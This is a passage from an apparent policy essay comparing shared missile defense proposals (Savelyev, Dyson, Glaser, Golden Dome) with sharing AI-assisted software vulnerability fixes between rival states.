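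Sharing would also have weakened the shield. If Soviet engineers had received working interceptors and their software, they could have tested decoys until they found some that fooled them. An American president would have had reason to keep the best version at home, and the Soviets would have had reason to suspect that this was happening. This problem is worse for an AI classifier than for a rocket, because a rocket's speed doesn't depend on whether the enemy has studied it.

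A shared defense makes more sense against a third party. In June 1992 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin agreed to work on a jointly controlled system against limited missile attacks, and experts from both countries began studying it. Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, describes a Russian official's argument that a joint defense would be legal because the ABM Treaty restricted only national ones. Savelyev thought this argument dishonest, since the treaty also banned transferring such systems to other countries. He wanted to scrap the treaty openly instead. The project faded after Clinton took office the next year.

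Savelyev also argued that defenses would make a first strike harder once both countries had cut their arsenals to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads. An attacker would need at least two warheads for each missile silo, and more to get past the interceptors. This is true of interceptors that protect silos, but a shield over the attacker's own cities would make a first strike more attractive by stopping the retaliation. Savelyev's argument does not address that case.

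### Fewer weapons first

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Weapons and Hope* (1984) for a world in which countries relied on defense and kept few or no offensive weapons. Like Donald Brennan, he wanted both sides to care more about protecting themselves than about destroying each other. But he was skeptical of elaborate weapons in space and thought defenses would be most useful after deep cuts in offensive weapons.

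Arithmetic supports that order. If a shield stops 99 percent of warheads, about 100 out of 10,000 still land. Against 20 warheads, the same shield has about an 82 percent chance of stopping them all. After nuclear weapons were abolished, a defense like that would greatly reduce what a country could gain by hiding a few bombs, and expecting that protection might make governments more willing to give up their own.

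Charles Glaser argued that two rivals with excellent shields could be worse off than two with none, and he doubted that they could safely reach the point where both had them. Hiding 20 warheads would matter little while each side had thousands, but it could decide who survives once each had only a handful and a good shield. The two sides would therefore need much stricter inspections just when cheating would bring the greatest advantage.

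Suppose each side has 300 warheads that would survive a first strike and 250 interceptors, each able to stop at most one warhead. At least 50 warheads would land. If both sides then cut their surviving warheads to 250 but keep all their interceptors, neither can be sure of landing any. Each would then rely on its own shield for protection and on the other's shield being no better, an equality that a software upgrade could end overnight.

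Dyson's world may well be better than one of mutual vulnerability. Glaser's objections are mostly about keeping it stable, and they would matter less if the two countries were no longer enemies. But then the countries would also have less need for the shields, except against third countries and accidents.

### What is on offer now

Current criticism of Golden Dome is closer to an argument for limits than for sharing. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the system could start an arms race without providing the promised protection, and would be nearly unaffordable. A promise to stop after the modest first stage of the Pentagon's plan would reassure Russia and China more if it came with a limit on interceptors that they could verify. Trump has talked about including Canada in the shield, but none of the main plans would extend it to Russia or China.

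Network defense is easier to share. Anthropic has widened access to its models that find software flaws, but it wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead, so this sharing does not extend to rivals. By contrast, Healey and Jervis's 2020 proposal for joint work on internet security included China.

The United States could give China repaired software without handing over the model that found the flaws. China could also use that model to break into American networks. Unlike a missile shield, a patch or a machine-checked proof doesn't stop working because a rival has studied it. Attackers can study a patch to find the old flaw, but that only helps them against people who haven't installed the patch.
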